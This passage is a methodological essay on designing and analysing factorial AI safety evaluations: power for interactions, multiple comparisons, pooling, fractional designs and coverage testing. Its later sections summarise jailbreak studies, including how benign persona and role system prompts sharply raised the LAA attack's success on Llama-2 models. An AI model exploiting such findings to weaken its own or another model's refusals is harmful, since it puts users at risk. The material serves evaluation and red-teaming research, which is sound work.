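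Power is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant result when the effect is real. At the usual 5% level, 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to reach the significance threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of estimates exceed it). In a study with this power for its main effect, the interaction is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, which gives 10% power to detect it. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

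### The assumption behind the number

The factor of 16 rests on a guess that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, although the doubling of the standard error is arithmetic. If the treatment's effect is 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the interaction is as large as the main effect and requires 4 times the sample size. If the effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect and requires the same sample size. Gelman gives similar cases and agreed with a commenter that 16 holds for "one particular set of assumptions".

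The required increase in sample size can differ even within one study. In the invented table near the start, the main effects were 12.5 points for language and 7.5 for quantization, and the interaction was 5. Detecting that interaction takes 25 times as many prompts as detecting the effect of language, but only nine times as many as detecting the effect of quantization.

MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* argues that interactions in a 2×2 experiment are as easy to detect as main effects. In its simulations, both have about 35% power. The simulations code each factor's levels as −1 and +1 and give the main effects and the interaction equal coefficients, so each factor has an effect at only one level of the other factor. Gelman's factor is also 1 in this case, so the result is consistent with his.

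*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the more favorable convention to Yates, who halved the difference between the two differences partly to give interactions and main effects equal standard errors. Halving the interaction also halves its standard error, so the convention doesn't change how many prompts a researcher needs to detect a given gap in percentage points.

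Researchers often find an effect in one condition and then test whether it disappears in another. For example, a team that knows quantization weakens refusals in English might test whether it also does so in Korean. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the second study needs at least twice as many subjects per cell to have the same power as the first. It also has four cells instead of two, so its total sample must be at least four times as large. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, the second study needs four times as many subjects per cell. Crossovers need fewer subjects, and some require only 30% to 50% more per cell than the first study.

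### Sample sizes for attack success rates

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p). If all four cells have rates near p and each gets its own random sample of n prompts, then

standard error of the interaction = √(4p(1 − p)/n)

With rates near 20% and 300 prompts per cell, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 0.2 × 0.8/300) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives about 13 points, the smallest interaction that the study has an 80% chance of detecting.

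| Prompts per cell | Detectable interaction | Detectable main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 22 points | 11 points |
| 300 | 13 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,000 | 7 points | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 5 points | 2.5 points |

Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 2,000 prompts per cell, or 8,000 answers across four cells. Few safety studies are nearly that large. IndicSafeEval had about thirty prompts per combination, and Hawkins and colleagues tested each model on 440 harmful requests per language. If a study of this size finds no significant interaction, there may be none, or there may be one large enough to matter to users that the study failed to detect.

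The formula is only a guide, because it assumes similar rates and independent answers. Simulation handles more realistic designs. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets for each possible sample size and counted how often the interaction was significant. It also tested interactions smaller than the one it had assumed. Reaching 80% power took 608 attack sequences if the interaction was 75% as large as assumed, and 1,216 if it was half as large. This check is especially useful when the assumed effect comes from a small pilot, because significant estimates from small studies tend to be exaggerated.

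### What reusing the same prompts gains

Most crossed evaluations send the same requests to every cell, which makes them more precise than the table suggests. Some requests are harder to refuse than others in every condition, and much of this variation cancels out when cells are compared.

The researcher can score each unsafe answer as 1 and each safe answer as 0, then calculate an interaction for each prompt by taking the score in the combined cell, subtracting the scores in the two single-factor cells, and adding the baseline score. The average across the n prompts is the overall interaction, and the standard deviation of the per-prompt values divided by √n is its standard error. If every cell has an unsafe rate of p and outcomes in every pair of cells have a correlation of ρ across prompts, the variance of the overall interaction falls from 4p(1 − p)/n to 4p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n.

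A correlation of 0.5 would halve the variance. The study with 300 prompts could then detect an interaction of about 9 points instead of 13, and detecting 5 points would take about 1,000 prompts instead of 2,000. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) supports 0.5 as a sensible starting guess. It compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, the variance of the difference between them was usually about the same as the variance for one model alone, which is half of what separate sets of questions would give. But those evaluations tested correctness, and refusals may behave differently. Translation could also weaken the correlation, so a pilot should measure it.

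*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that, with 313 prompts sent under both conditions, the smallest detectable change in attack success rate was between 6 and 10 points, depending on the model. An interaction is the difference between two such changes. If their errors are independent, the smallest detectable interaction is √2 times as large, or between about 8 and 14 points.

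Asking for several answers to each prompt removes another source of noise. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Models changed their decision on 19.4% of prompts at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls the randomness in choosing each word) and on 7.8% at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature makes results more stable, but unlike averaging several answers, it can also change the average rate. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if they answer separate sets of questions, by 8 if they answer the same ones, and by only 2 to 4 if the researcher also averages repeated answers.

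However, repeated answers do not count as new prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, 195 rows of data come from only 75 distinct prompts. Treating the rows as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √(195/75) ≈ 1.6. The repeats also have to be newly generated. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked judges to score the same answers again, 99.8% of the repeat scores were initially identical to the first scores because the software had returned the saved first responses.

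### Why prompts cannot replace seeds, models or languages

Prompts reduce only the error that comes from the choice of prompts. A result can also depend on the random seed used in training, the model, the languages and the judge. Each source adds its own term to the variance of the estimated interaction:

variance = (variance between prompts)/(number of prompts) + (variance between seeds)/(number of seeds) + …

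With one seed, adding prompts does not change the second term. Anand used 350,000 judgments to measure the equivalent limit for judges. On the MT-Bench benchmark, reaching a reliability of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, took 77 items with one judge or 30 items with two. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items.

Seeds matter most when a factor involves training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A researcher who trained one model in each of two conditions could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the training data.

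If the same fine-tuned model answers in both languages, any effect of the seed that is equal in both cancels out of the interaction, and only the part that differs between languages remains. Suppose this part has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. With one seed, an interaction would have to be at least 14 points (2.8 × 5) to be detected with 80% power, even with unlimited prompts. With three seeds, it would have to be at least about 8 points if the researcher already knew the variation between seeds, and more if the researcher had to estimate that variation from the same three seeds.

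The original training run also matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 sets of training data, with three original training runs per set and two safety-training seeds per run. The training data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models gave in to jailbreaks, the original run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, although the uncertainty around each figure was wide. When two models came from different original runs, the same one of 91 attack templates worked best on both in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the safety-training seed differed. An interaction between attack type and data found by comparing two models could therefore be due to chance differences between their training runs.

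Most teams cannot repeat the training of a large model, so they have to limit their claim or test more models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the claim is about a specific set of models, the researcher can treat them as fixed, and more prompts will make the answer more precise. If the claim is about language models in general, the models are a sample, and the uncertainty depends on how many models are in it and how much they vary.

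The same applies to languages. Ten thousand prompts can show that quantization harms one model more in Korean than in English, but with only one non-Latin-script language, they can't show that it does more harm in non-Latin scripts generally. Marchisio and colleagues compared five Latin-script languages with four others, so a general claim about script would rest on nine units, however many questions each language had. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) connects this mistake to what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy, in which a researcher analyzes a sample of words or pictures as if no others existed.

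### Too many comparisons

A large grid creates a different problem because it allows so many comparisons. The 180-cell grid of nine languages, four precisions and five attacks allows 15 independent comparisons for main effects, 68 for two-way interactions (8 × 3 + 8 × 4 + 3 × 4) and 96 for the three-way interaction.

If none of the 68 two-way interactions is real, a researcher who tests each at the 5% level should expect about 3.4 false positives, and the chance of at least one is about 97% if the tests are independent. *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* (2014) calculates that even an exploratory analysis of three two-level factors, which contains seven tests, has about a 30% chance of at least one false positive. With four factors and 15 tests, the chance is about 54%. According to *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018), a survey of 819 psychology papers found that only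 about 1% of researchers allowed for the number of tests.

The three-way comparisons are also very noisy. Suppose the grid has 200 independent prompts per cell and rates near 20%. Estimating how much the interaction between Korean and 4-bit precision differs between two attacks requires eight cells. The standard error of that estimate is √(8 × 0.16/200) = 8 points, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more.

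One remedy is a stricter threshold, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 68 tests would then need a p-value below about 0.07%, and keeping 80% power for each would take about 2.3 times as many prompts.

A team needs fewer prompts if it chooses a few comparisons before seeing the data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to preregister which tests they will correct together. A team could preregister a single contrast that tests whether moving from full precision to 4 bits raises the harmful rate more in the eight other languages, on average, than in English. It would not have to correct for the other 67 comparisons, provided that it labelled them exploratory. With independent prompts, averaging over eight languages also cuts the variance by 44% compared with testing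 one of them against English. But the average can hide a language that behaves differently, so the team would have to preregister a separate contrast for any language it had a specific reason to suspect.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling suits a researcher who wants an estimate for every language. It is a compromise between estimating each language separately, which is noisy, and giving every language the same average, which ignores real differences. In simple form,

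pooled estimate = average + w × (raw estimate − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the raw estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true interactions across languages, which the model estimates from the data. Pooling shrinks raw estimates most when they are noisy and far from the average. Suppose the average interaction is 2 points, τ is 3 and the raw estimate for Korean is 14. If s is 5, then w = 9/34 = 0.26 and the pooled estimate is about 5 points. If more data reduces s to 1, w rises to 0.9 and the pooled estimate to about 13.

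*DEPART* (2026) uses this kind of model to compare languages, benchmarks and language models, partly because many of its language-benchmark cells have only one trial. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling when some items have far more answers than others.

The pooled average should not replace the individual estimates. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), moving from the short to the long condition lowered accuracy by 12.7 points under one regime and 1.73 under another, an interaction of about 11 points. But in separate analyses of each model, three Qwen models showed the effect clearly and a Mistral model showed no clear effect. Pooling can also understate a real exception, so if one combination looks dangerous, the team should test it again with new prompts before accepting the smaller pooled figure.

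### Running only some of the cells

Fractional factorial designs use fewer cells by relying on the sparsity of effects, the common finding that main effects and two-way interactions explain most of the variation in an experiment's results. If higher-order interactions are close to zero, researchers can leave out the cells needed to measure them.

Running only some of the cells causes aliasing. Suppose a researcher wants to cross language, precision and attack, with two levels each, but runs only four of the eight cells. The rates below are invented.

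| Language | Precision | Attack | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language | Full | None | 15% |
| English | 4-bit | None | 10% |
| English | Full | Jailbreak | 30% |
| Second language | 4-bit | Jailbreak | 70% |

The average is 42.5% in the second language and 20% in English, but the 22.5-point difference could come entirely from quantization making the jailbreak work better. One second-language cell changes both precision and attack and the other changes neither, while each English cell changes exactly one. The main effect of language is therefore aliased with the interaction between precision and attack, and more prompts in these four cells would never separate them.

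A design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, describes which effects the design mixes together. At resolution III, as in this example, main effects are mixed with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are separate from two-way interactions, but some two-way interactions are mixed with each other. Resolution V separates all main effects and two-way interactions from one another, as *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains. Three-way interactions can still bias the two-way estimates.

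Very small fractions of a full factorial design are of little use for studying interactions. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) describes a design that fits seven two-level factors into 16 runs instead of 128. The estimated main effect of factor A is then the sum of eight effects, including two two-way interactions.

### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to test whether published improvements to language models still help when combined. The five changes were a gate on the attention layers (G), the Muon optimizer (M), extra normalization (S), mixture-of-experts layers (E) that send each token through only some of the network, and a hybrid (H) that replaces six attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that needs less compute. Testing all 32 combinations would be expensive because each one requires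 training a model, so Sengupta chose the 16 with an odd number of changes switched on and trained each with two random seeds.

The outcome was loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so negative numbers are improvements. These are the five main effects and the three largest interactions:

| Effect on loss | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| E (experts) | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
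| M (Muon) | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H (hybrid) | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S (normalization) | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| G (gate) | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| M × H, or G × S × E | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| G × M, or S × E × H | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| S × E, or G × M × H | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |

The four largest gains mostly combined, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 with both seeds. The interactions were smaller but appeared again with the second seed. They still matter for individual choices. If the three-way effects are negligible, Muon lowers the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and 0.038 with it, so the hybrid removes more than a third of Muon's benefit. (Sengupta's interactions include Yates's factor of one half, so the difference is twice the figure in the table.)

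Testing one change at a time can mislead. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, about as much as the extra normalization did on average, but it made almost no difference across the selected combinations.

Each of the last three rows lists two effects because the design can't distinguish them. The estimate labelled M × H is the sum of that interaction and the three-way interaction of G, S and E. Running a second seed doesn't separate them, because it estimates the same sum. Two large effects with opposite signs could also cancel and give an estimate near zero.

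#### How repeated runs changed the noise estimate

With one run per combination, Sengupta had 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate: an overall average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions. Such a model fits the results perfectly, so it leaves nothing from which to estimate random error. Sengupta first estimated the error with Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are close to zero and treats their typical spread as noise. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 for the loss across identical runs. Sengupta then repeated the runs and measured a standard deviation of only 0.0036.

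Lenth's method overestimated the noise because many of the effects were real. Under its estimate, only the experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out. Under the estimate from repeated runs, normalization and six of the ten two-way interactions did too. It is therefore risky to assume sparsity both when leaving out cells and when estimating the noise. The repeated-run estimate also has limits. It assumes that every combination is equally variable and that errors are independent, but runs with the same seed shared their training data.

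The 32 training runs could have covered all 32 combinations once. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) cites a finding by Pashley and Bind that a fraction and a full design with the same number of units are equally precise if each effect is the same for every unit. The full design would have separated the effects that Sengupta's design left aliased, but without repeated runs it would not have given the direct measure of noise that turned out to be valuable.

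### A pilot, a fraction or a full grid

A 2×2 design is best when the researcher has a specific interaction in mind, particularly one that a mechanism predicts. It puts all the prompts into the four cells that matter and needs no correction for dozens of other tests. The researcher should choose levels far enough apart to produce a clear effect, without pushing any cell close to 0% or 100%. A pilot with 100 shared prompts requires only 400 answers. At a correlation of 0.5 and rates near 20%, it would reliably detect only interactions of about 16 percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a smaller one. The pilot is mainly useful for measuring the rates, the correlation between cells and the variation between repeated answers, which the researcher can use to calculate the size of the main study. If the interaction involves training, some of the budget should go to additional seeds.

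Running only a fraction of the cells makes sense when there are at least five two-level factors and each cell is expensive to set up, for example because every combination requires a new training run. With four factors, a half-fraction has eight cells, but separating the average, four main effects and six two-way interactions takes at least 11. With five factors, separating the average, main effects and two-way interactions takes at least 16 cells, exactly the number in a half-fraction. The researcher also needs a good reason to expect small three-way interactions, and enough money to repeat some runs.

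Running only a fraction of the cells saves much less in a typical evaluation of finished models. Once the four versions of the model, nine translations and five attacks exist, any of the 180 combinations is easy to run. Most of the cost is in generating the answers, and 36,000 answers cost the same when they are spread over fewer cells. Estimating the overall mean, the 15 main-effect terms and the 68 two-way interaction terms would also take at least 84 cells.

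Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) faced a larger version of this problem in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. They studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering, with eight design choices and 30,720 possible combinations. They planned 242 runs, just above the 232 quantities needed to estimate every main effect and two-way interaction. But they dropped 63 runs after a separate test showed that one option made no measurable difference, and 12 more runs failed. The remaining 167 were too few to estimate all the interactions directly, but the researchers could still compare predicted and actual gains for chosen combinations. The three largest individual improvements in search quality added up to 46.6%, while a system that combined them improved by 17.2%. A team that needs every two-way interaction should plan more runs than the minimum, because some will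 fail.

A full grid is worth running when the researcher needs the rate in every cell, for example because a company will offer all those combinations to users, or wants to test one rule that should predict the whole grid. The cells should also be easy to set up. Each cell then needs enough prompts to give a useful estimate by itself. With 200 prompts and a rate near 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. That may be enough to find a combination that fails badly, but it is too wide a margin to rank 180 combinations.

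## When combinations behave idiosyncratically

Some interactions are real and pass every check on the judge and the sample size, but they don't help predict other interactions or how the next model will behave. A team can rerun a combination, get the same large effect each time, and then see it vanish with a different attack or reverse in a different model.

### One persona and three attacks

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, studied how a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation, changes the success of jailbreaks. They tested seven open models against three published attacks, called PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN. Each model ran once without a persona and once with each of five personas, which describe the Big Five personality traits and had nothing to do with safety. The attack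 text stayed the same throughout, and each cell had 50 harmful requests. These are some of the results:

| Attacks that succeeded | No persona | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, PAIR | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2 7B, AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
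| Llama-2 13B, LAA | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |

At least one persona raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 model-attack pairs, but chance alone would produce almost as high a count. If the six conditions were interchangeable, the one without a persona would have the highest rate about one time in six, so some persona would beat it in 17 or 18 pairs, or slightly fewer allowing for ties. In nine of the 18 pairs, the largest rise was only one or two requests out of 50.

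The conscientious persona's effect on Llama-2 7B is much too large for that explanation. It raised LAA's success rate by 56 points and left AutoDAN's unchanged. For PAIR, the paper's text reports a rise of 4 points and its detailed results show a fall of 2, but either change amounts to only one or two requests. Without an attack, the model gave no harmful answers with any persona. LAA succeeded less often than AutoDAN without the conscientious persona and far more often with it. This is a crossover interaction, so no change of scale can remove it. A general increase in compliance can't explain it either, because AutoDAN's success rate started higher and didn't change.

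When Park's team used 520 requests from the same source, the persona still raised LAA's success rate from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other sets of harmful requests, the rate was zero in all six conditions. The effect also depends on the temperature. At temperature zero, which the team used, LAA rarely worked without a persona. At temperature 1, it worked 20% of the time and the personas differed less.

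Which role prompts most helped an attack depended on the size of the model. Park and colleagues tested 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as an English tutor. All 15 raised LAA's success rate on Llama-2 7B, and 11 raised it on Llama-2 13B. A data analyst prompt raised the rate from 2% to 74% on the 7B model but lowered it from 14% to 12% on the 13B model. A philosophy tutor prompt had the largest effect on the 13B model (64%) and one of the smallest on the 7B model (24%). Across all 15 prompts, the rank correlation between the two models is about zero, even though they belong to the same family.

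The best evidence of a pattern comes from rewording the personas. For Llama-2 13B and LAA, the team wrote ten paraphrases of each persona, and the five traits ranked in the same order by average success rate as they had with the original wordings. But the original agreeable persona had lowered the rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%, so a developer who chose that persona for its apparent safety would have lost the benefit by rephrasing it.

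Other prompt changes are no more predictable when combined. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) found reinforcement in only 5–14% of ordered pairs, depending on the model, and no pair helped consistently on all three.

### Predicting success without explaining it

To look for an explanation, Park's team recorded Llama-2 13B's internal activations just before it began each of 300 answers to LAA, 50 in each of the six conditions. They then trained a simple classifier to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and used the resulting axis to score every prompt. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 97% of the time. Conditions with higher average scores also had higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.94.

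The correlation provides little evidence beyond the classifier's accuracy. If successes score high and failures score low, a condition with more successes will have a higher average score, whatever caused the successes. The 15 role prompts were a harder test because the classifier had not been trained on them. Across those prompts, the correlation was 0.61, so the axis accounted for about 37% of the variation between them.

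Park and colleagues call the axis refusal-related, but it may not be the same as the refusal direction that controls refusals across many languages. The axis comes from comparing the outcomes of one attack, whereas the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones.

They also acknowledge they haven't shown that the axis is a cause. A classifier can pick up a signal that accompanies success without producing it, such as a trace of the persona's wording. To test this, a researcher could measure how far the conscientious persona shifts Llama-2 7B's activations along the axis, then add that shift when the persona is absent and subtract it when the persona is present. If the axis causes the effect, adding the shift should raise LAA's success from 2% toward 58%, and subtracting it should bring the refusals back. A shift of the same size in a random direction should do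 neither.

Success would not explain why the persona helps LAA but not AutoDAN. To find out, the researcher would need to measure how far the persona moves prompts along the axis under each attack. If it moves LAA prompts far and AutoDAN prompts hardly at all, the interaction arises earlier, when the model combines the persona with the attack text. If it moves both equally, something other than position on this axis must determine whether AutoDAN succeeds.

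### Combined instructions in code generation

Interactions without a portable rule also occur when nobody is attacking the model. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) crossed three ordinary features of programming prompts, each with three levels: output format (plain code, JSON or XML), persona (none, a generic developer or a senior Python expert) and urgency (none, moderate or an emergency). They gave 164 Python problems to five OpenAI models under all 27 combinations and ran the resulting code against tests, so the study needed no judge.

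The largest interaction was −12.2 points, in GPT-4o-mini, for JSON with the expert persona and moderate urgency. The model solved 73.2% of the problems with this combination, while adding the three separate effects to the baseline predicted 85.4%. The paper describes this as a degradation equal to about 20 more failures per 164 problems, but those failures are relative to the prediction. With a plain prompt, the model solved 73.8%, or about one more problem than with the combination. The separate gains disappeared when the constraints were combined, which matters to a developer who expected to keep them.

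GPT-4o-mini fell short of the additive prediction in all eight combinations of three constraints, by 7.6 points on average. These are not eight independent confirmations because every prediction uses the same baseline:

prediction = format alone + persona alone + urgency alone − 2 × baseline

If the baseline is too low by chance, every prediction is too high by twice the error. A baseline that was 3.8 points (about six problems) too low would produce the entire average shortfall. Some error of this kind is plausible, because the 27 conditions averaged about 78.5%, well above the baseline of 73.8%. Repeating the baseline run several times, or using a second set of problems, would show how much of the interaction remains.

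The pattern also changed between models:

| Average shortfall from the additive prediction | With JSON | With XML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 points | 4.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 points | 7.3 points |

Jadhav and colleagues suggest that JSON's stricter syntax adds to the burden of the other instructions. This fits the GPT-4o-mini results, but in GPT-4o the shortfall is larger with XML than with JSON. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the combined prompts did slightly better than predicted on average. The average effects of format and persona held across more of the models. XML did better than JSON on average in both GPT-4o models, though format made almost no difference in the GPT-4.1 models, and personas had little average effect in any of the four.

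The fifth model, o3-mini, solved only 59.8% with a plain prompt and about 88% when asked for JSON or XML. The team attributes the difference to the model's hidden reasoning. The difference may also be a measurement fault, since the program that extracts code from an answer follows a different procedure for each format. Reading some of the failed answers to the plain prompt would settle this.

### Combined components in retrieval systems

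Levy and colleagues found a more consistent pattern in the document-search systems described earlier, where the three best search improvements together delivered little more than a third of the predicted gain. In 17 combinations they checked, the gain always fell short of the prediction, but the shortfall varied from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%.

The likely reason is that several components do the same job. Two interactions remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and both involved the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that the system can find passages with similar meanings. One was with reranking, in which another model reorders the search results. Levy and colleagues suggest that a good embedding model leaves the reranker fewer mistakes to fix. Someone building a new system could use this explanation to predict that overlapping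 components will add less than the sum of their separate gains.

The rule did not extend to faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer's claims. The components' separate gains predicted a 28% improvement in faithfulness, and the best complete system achieved 32%. The match may be partly luck, because the 32% comes from the best of many systems, which might not contain the same components as the prediction. Before running the study, the team had also set a test that interactions between pairs of components should explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, but they explained less than that.

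Even rankings of whole systems changed with the setting. A simple design gave the best search results in collections of 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one led from 25,000 upward and was 13.7% better at 200,000. A main effect can also fail to carry over from one study to another. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which crossed embedding models with language models on legal questions, found that the choice of embedding model affected both correctness and whether the documents supported the answer. In the study by Levy and colleagues, that choice affected search quality but hardly affected faithfulness.

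### A test for structure

A researcher can measure how much of a pattern carries over by trying to predict results that played no part in finding it. Before looking at the data, the team sets aside some cells from the models it will study, along with several whole models, including at least one from a different family. It then fits a regression to the rest:

log-odds of a harmful answer = model + language + precision + attack + a few interactions

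Fitting the main effects to all the available cells avoids relying on a single baseline. The team can keep the number of interactions small by including only those that a mechanism predicts or by letting the fitting procedure select them. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) takes the second approach for parts of a prompt, using a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unimportant parts and interactions to zero.

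A new model needs a few measurements of its own, because other models' results don't determine its overall refusal rate. The team can measure the model's baseline and single-factor cells, then predict its combined cells and test whether interactions learned from other models make those predictions more accurate.

Observed rates contain random error, so even a correct prediction will typically miss by about 2.8 points with 200 independent prompts and a rate near 20%. If a team finds a typical error of 10 points, subtracting the squared noise leaves √(10² − 2.8²) = 9.6 points, so almost all of the error comes from something missing from the regression. Repeating the runs with new samples, and with new seeds where training is involved, gives a better estimate of the noise than the formula behind the 2.8-point figure.

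| Unused cells of the studied models | Combined cells of new models | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects predict them to within noise | Main effects predict them to within noise | No interaction is needed |
| Adding interactions brings the error down to noise | Adding interactions brings the error down to noise | The interactions follow a shared rule |
| Adding interactions brings the error down to noise | Adding interactions does not help | Each model has its own pattern |
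| The error stays well above noise | The error stays well above noise | The combinations are idiosyncratic, or the regression lacks an important factor |

Jadhav and colleagues' published figures allow a rough version of this test. For GPT-4o's eight combinations of three constraints, the additive prediction misses by 4.3 points on average. Correcting each prediction by the interaction found for the same combination in GPT-4o-mini increases the average miss to 6.5 points, so the detailed pattern of interactions doesn't carry over even to the larger model in the same family. Subtracting GPT-4o-mini's average shortfall of 7.6 points from every prediction instead reduces the average miss slightly, to 3.6 points. But this general shortfall doesn't carry over to the GPT-4.1 models, for which the same subtraction would make the predictions about nine points too low on average.

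GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do not share one pattern at different strengths, since JSON has the larger shortfall in one model and XML in the other. If GPT-4o's interactions were half the size of GPT-4o-mini's in every combination, one extra number would describe the difference. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) relies on a similar idea, that a few hidden scores for each model and each context can account for a whole table of results, so missing entries can be predicted from a partly filled table.

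The test can give different results for different factors in the same grid. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a full crossing on 16 models that accept images. Images relevant to the request generally increased harmful answers across the models, but the effect of putting the instruction in an image rather than in text depended on the model. A team with such results could reasonably expect, as a first guess, that relevant images would also increase harmful answers in a new model, but it would have to measure the effect of where the instruction appears again.

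### Covering combinations without explaining them

A company that can't predict which combinations will fail can still search for them through coverage testing, which aims to find failures before deployment whether or not anyone can explain them. Software engineers have done this for decades because a program with just 20 on-off settings has more than a million combinations, too many to test them all.

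The search is feasible because most software failures depend on only a few settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) cite a study of operating-system functions in which testing every individual value triggered more than 80% of the detected errors. According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), other studies found that testing all pairs of values could identify between 50% and 97% of faults. One medical device failed only when four conditions coincided, including a particular battery status and 31 days having passed. Kuhn summarizes six studies in which no failure required more than four to six factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive" but warns that they can't guarantee finding every defect.

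A covering array is a list of cells that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more if the tester wants stronger coverage. The invented four-cell design in the previous section, with two languages, two precisions and two attack conditions, is a covering array for pairs. It cannot separate the effect of language from the interaction between precision and attack, but it includes every pair of levels from different factors. If a 4-bit model fails whenever the jailbreak is used, one of the four cells will expose the failure.

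The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two levels each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen ones include every pair of levels from different factors. The grid of nine languages, four precisions and five attacks needs 45 combinations instead of 180, and 45 is the minimum because the languages and attacks alone form 45 pairs.

Some testers have applied these methods to language models. *ASTRAL* (2025) generates safety tests across combinations of harm category, writing style and persuasion technique, and proposes covering arrays to keep the number of tests manageable. *STELLAR* (2026) compares its own search method against a four-way coverage baseline.

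The evidence from ordinary software may not apply to language models. A conventional program usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur, so one test per combination is enough. A language model may fail on 5% of requests for a combination, and only on some attempts. Each combination therefore needs many requests, and testing fewer combinations reduces the work by less than their number suggests.

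*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) is the best test of covering arrays on AI models. It gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs and altered the photograph, the wording or both. The changes were mild, such as blur and typing errors, and each question had 40 versions with one change and 400 with two. One model correctly answered "Black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question contained character errors, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

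In the two Qwen models, between 26% and 29% of the questions that passed all 40 single-change tests failed at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. Testing only the strongest versions of each pair of changes would have missed some failures, since 11% to 14% of the questions that passed those tests failed at a milder setting. Wan and Wang reran the failures and reproduced about 90% of them, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the gap. However, each question faced 400 combined tests and only 40 single-change tests, and 400 different single changes might also have produced failures on some of the same questions.

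They then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. Covering arrays for pairs found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable Qwen questions, while starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%. An order learned from other models' failures on different photographs found about 80%, even though nobody had explained why those combinations caused failures. Testers should therefore start with the combinations that made earlier models fail, if they have those results, and otherwise use a covering array.

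### Counting prompts that fail anywhere

The results of a search need a different summary from an average attack success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose union coverage, the share of prompts that fail in at least one condition:

union coverage = prompts that fail in any tested condition / all prompts tested

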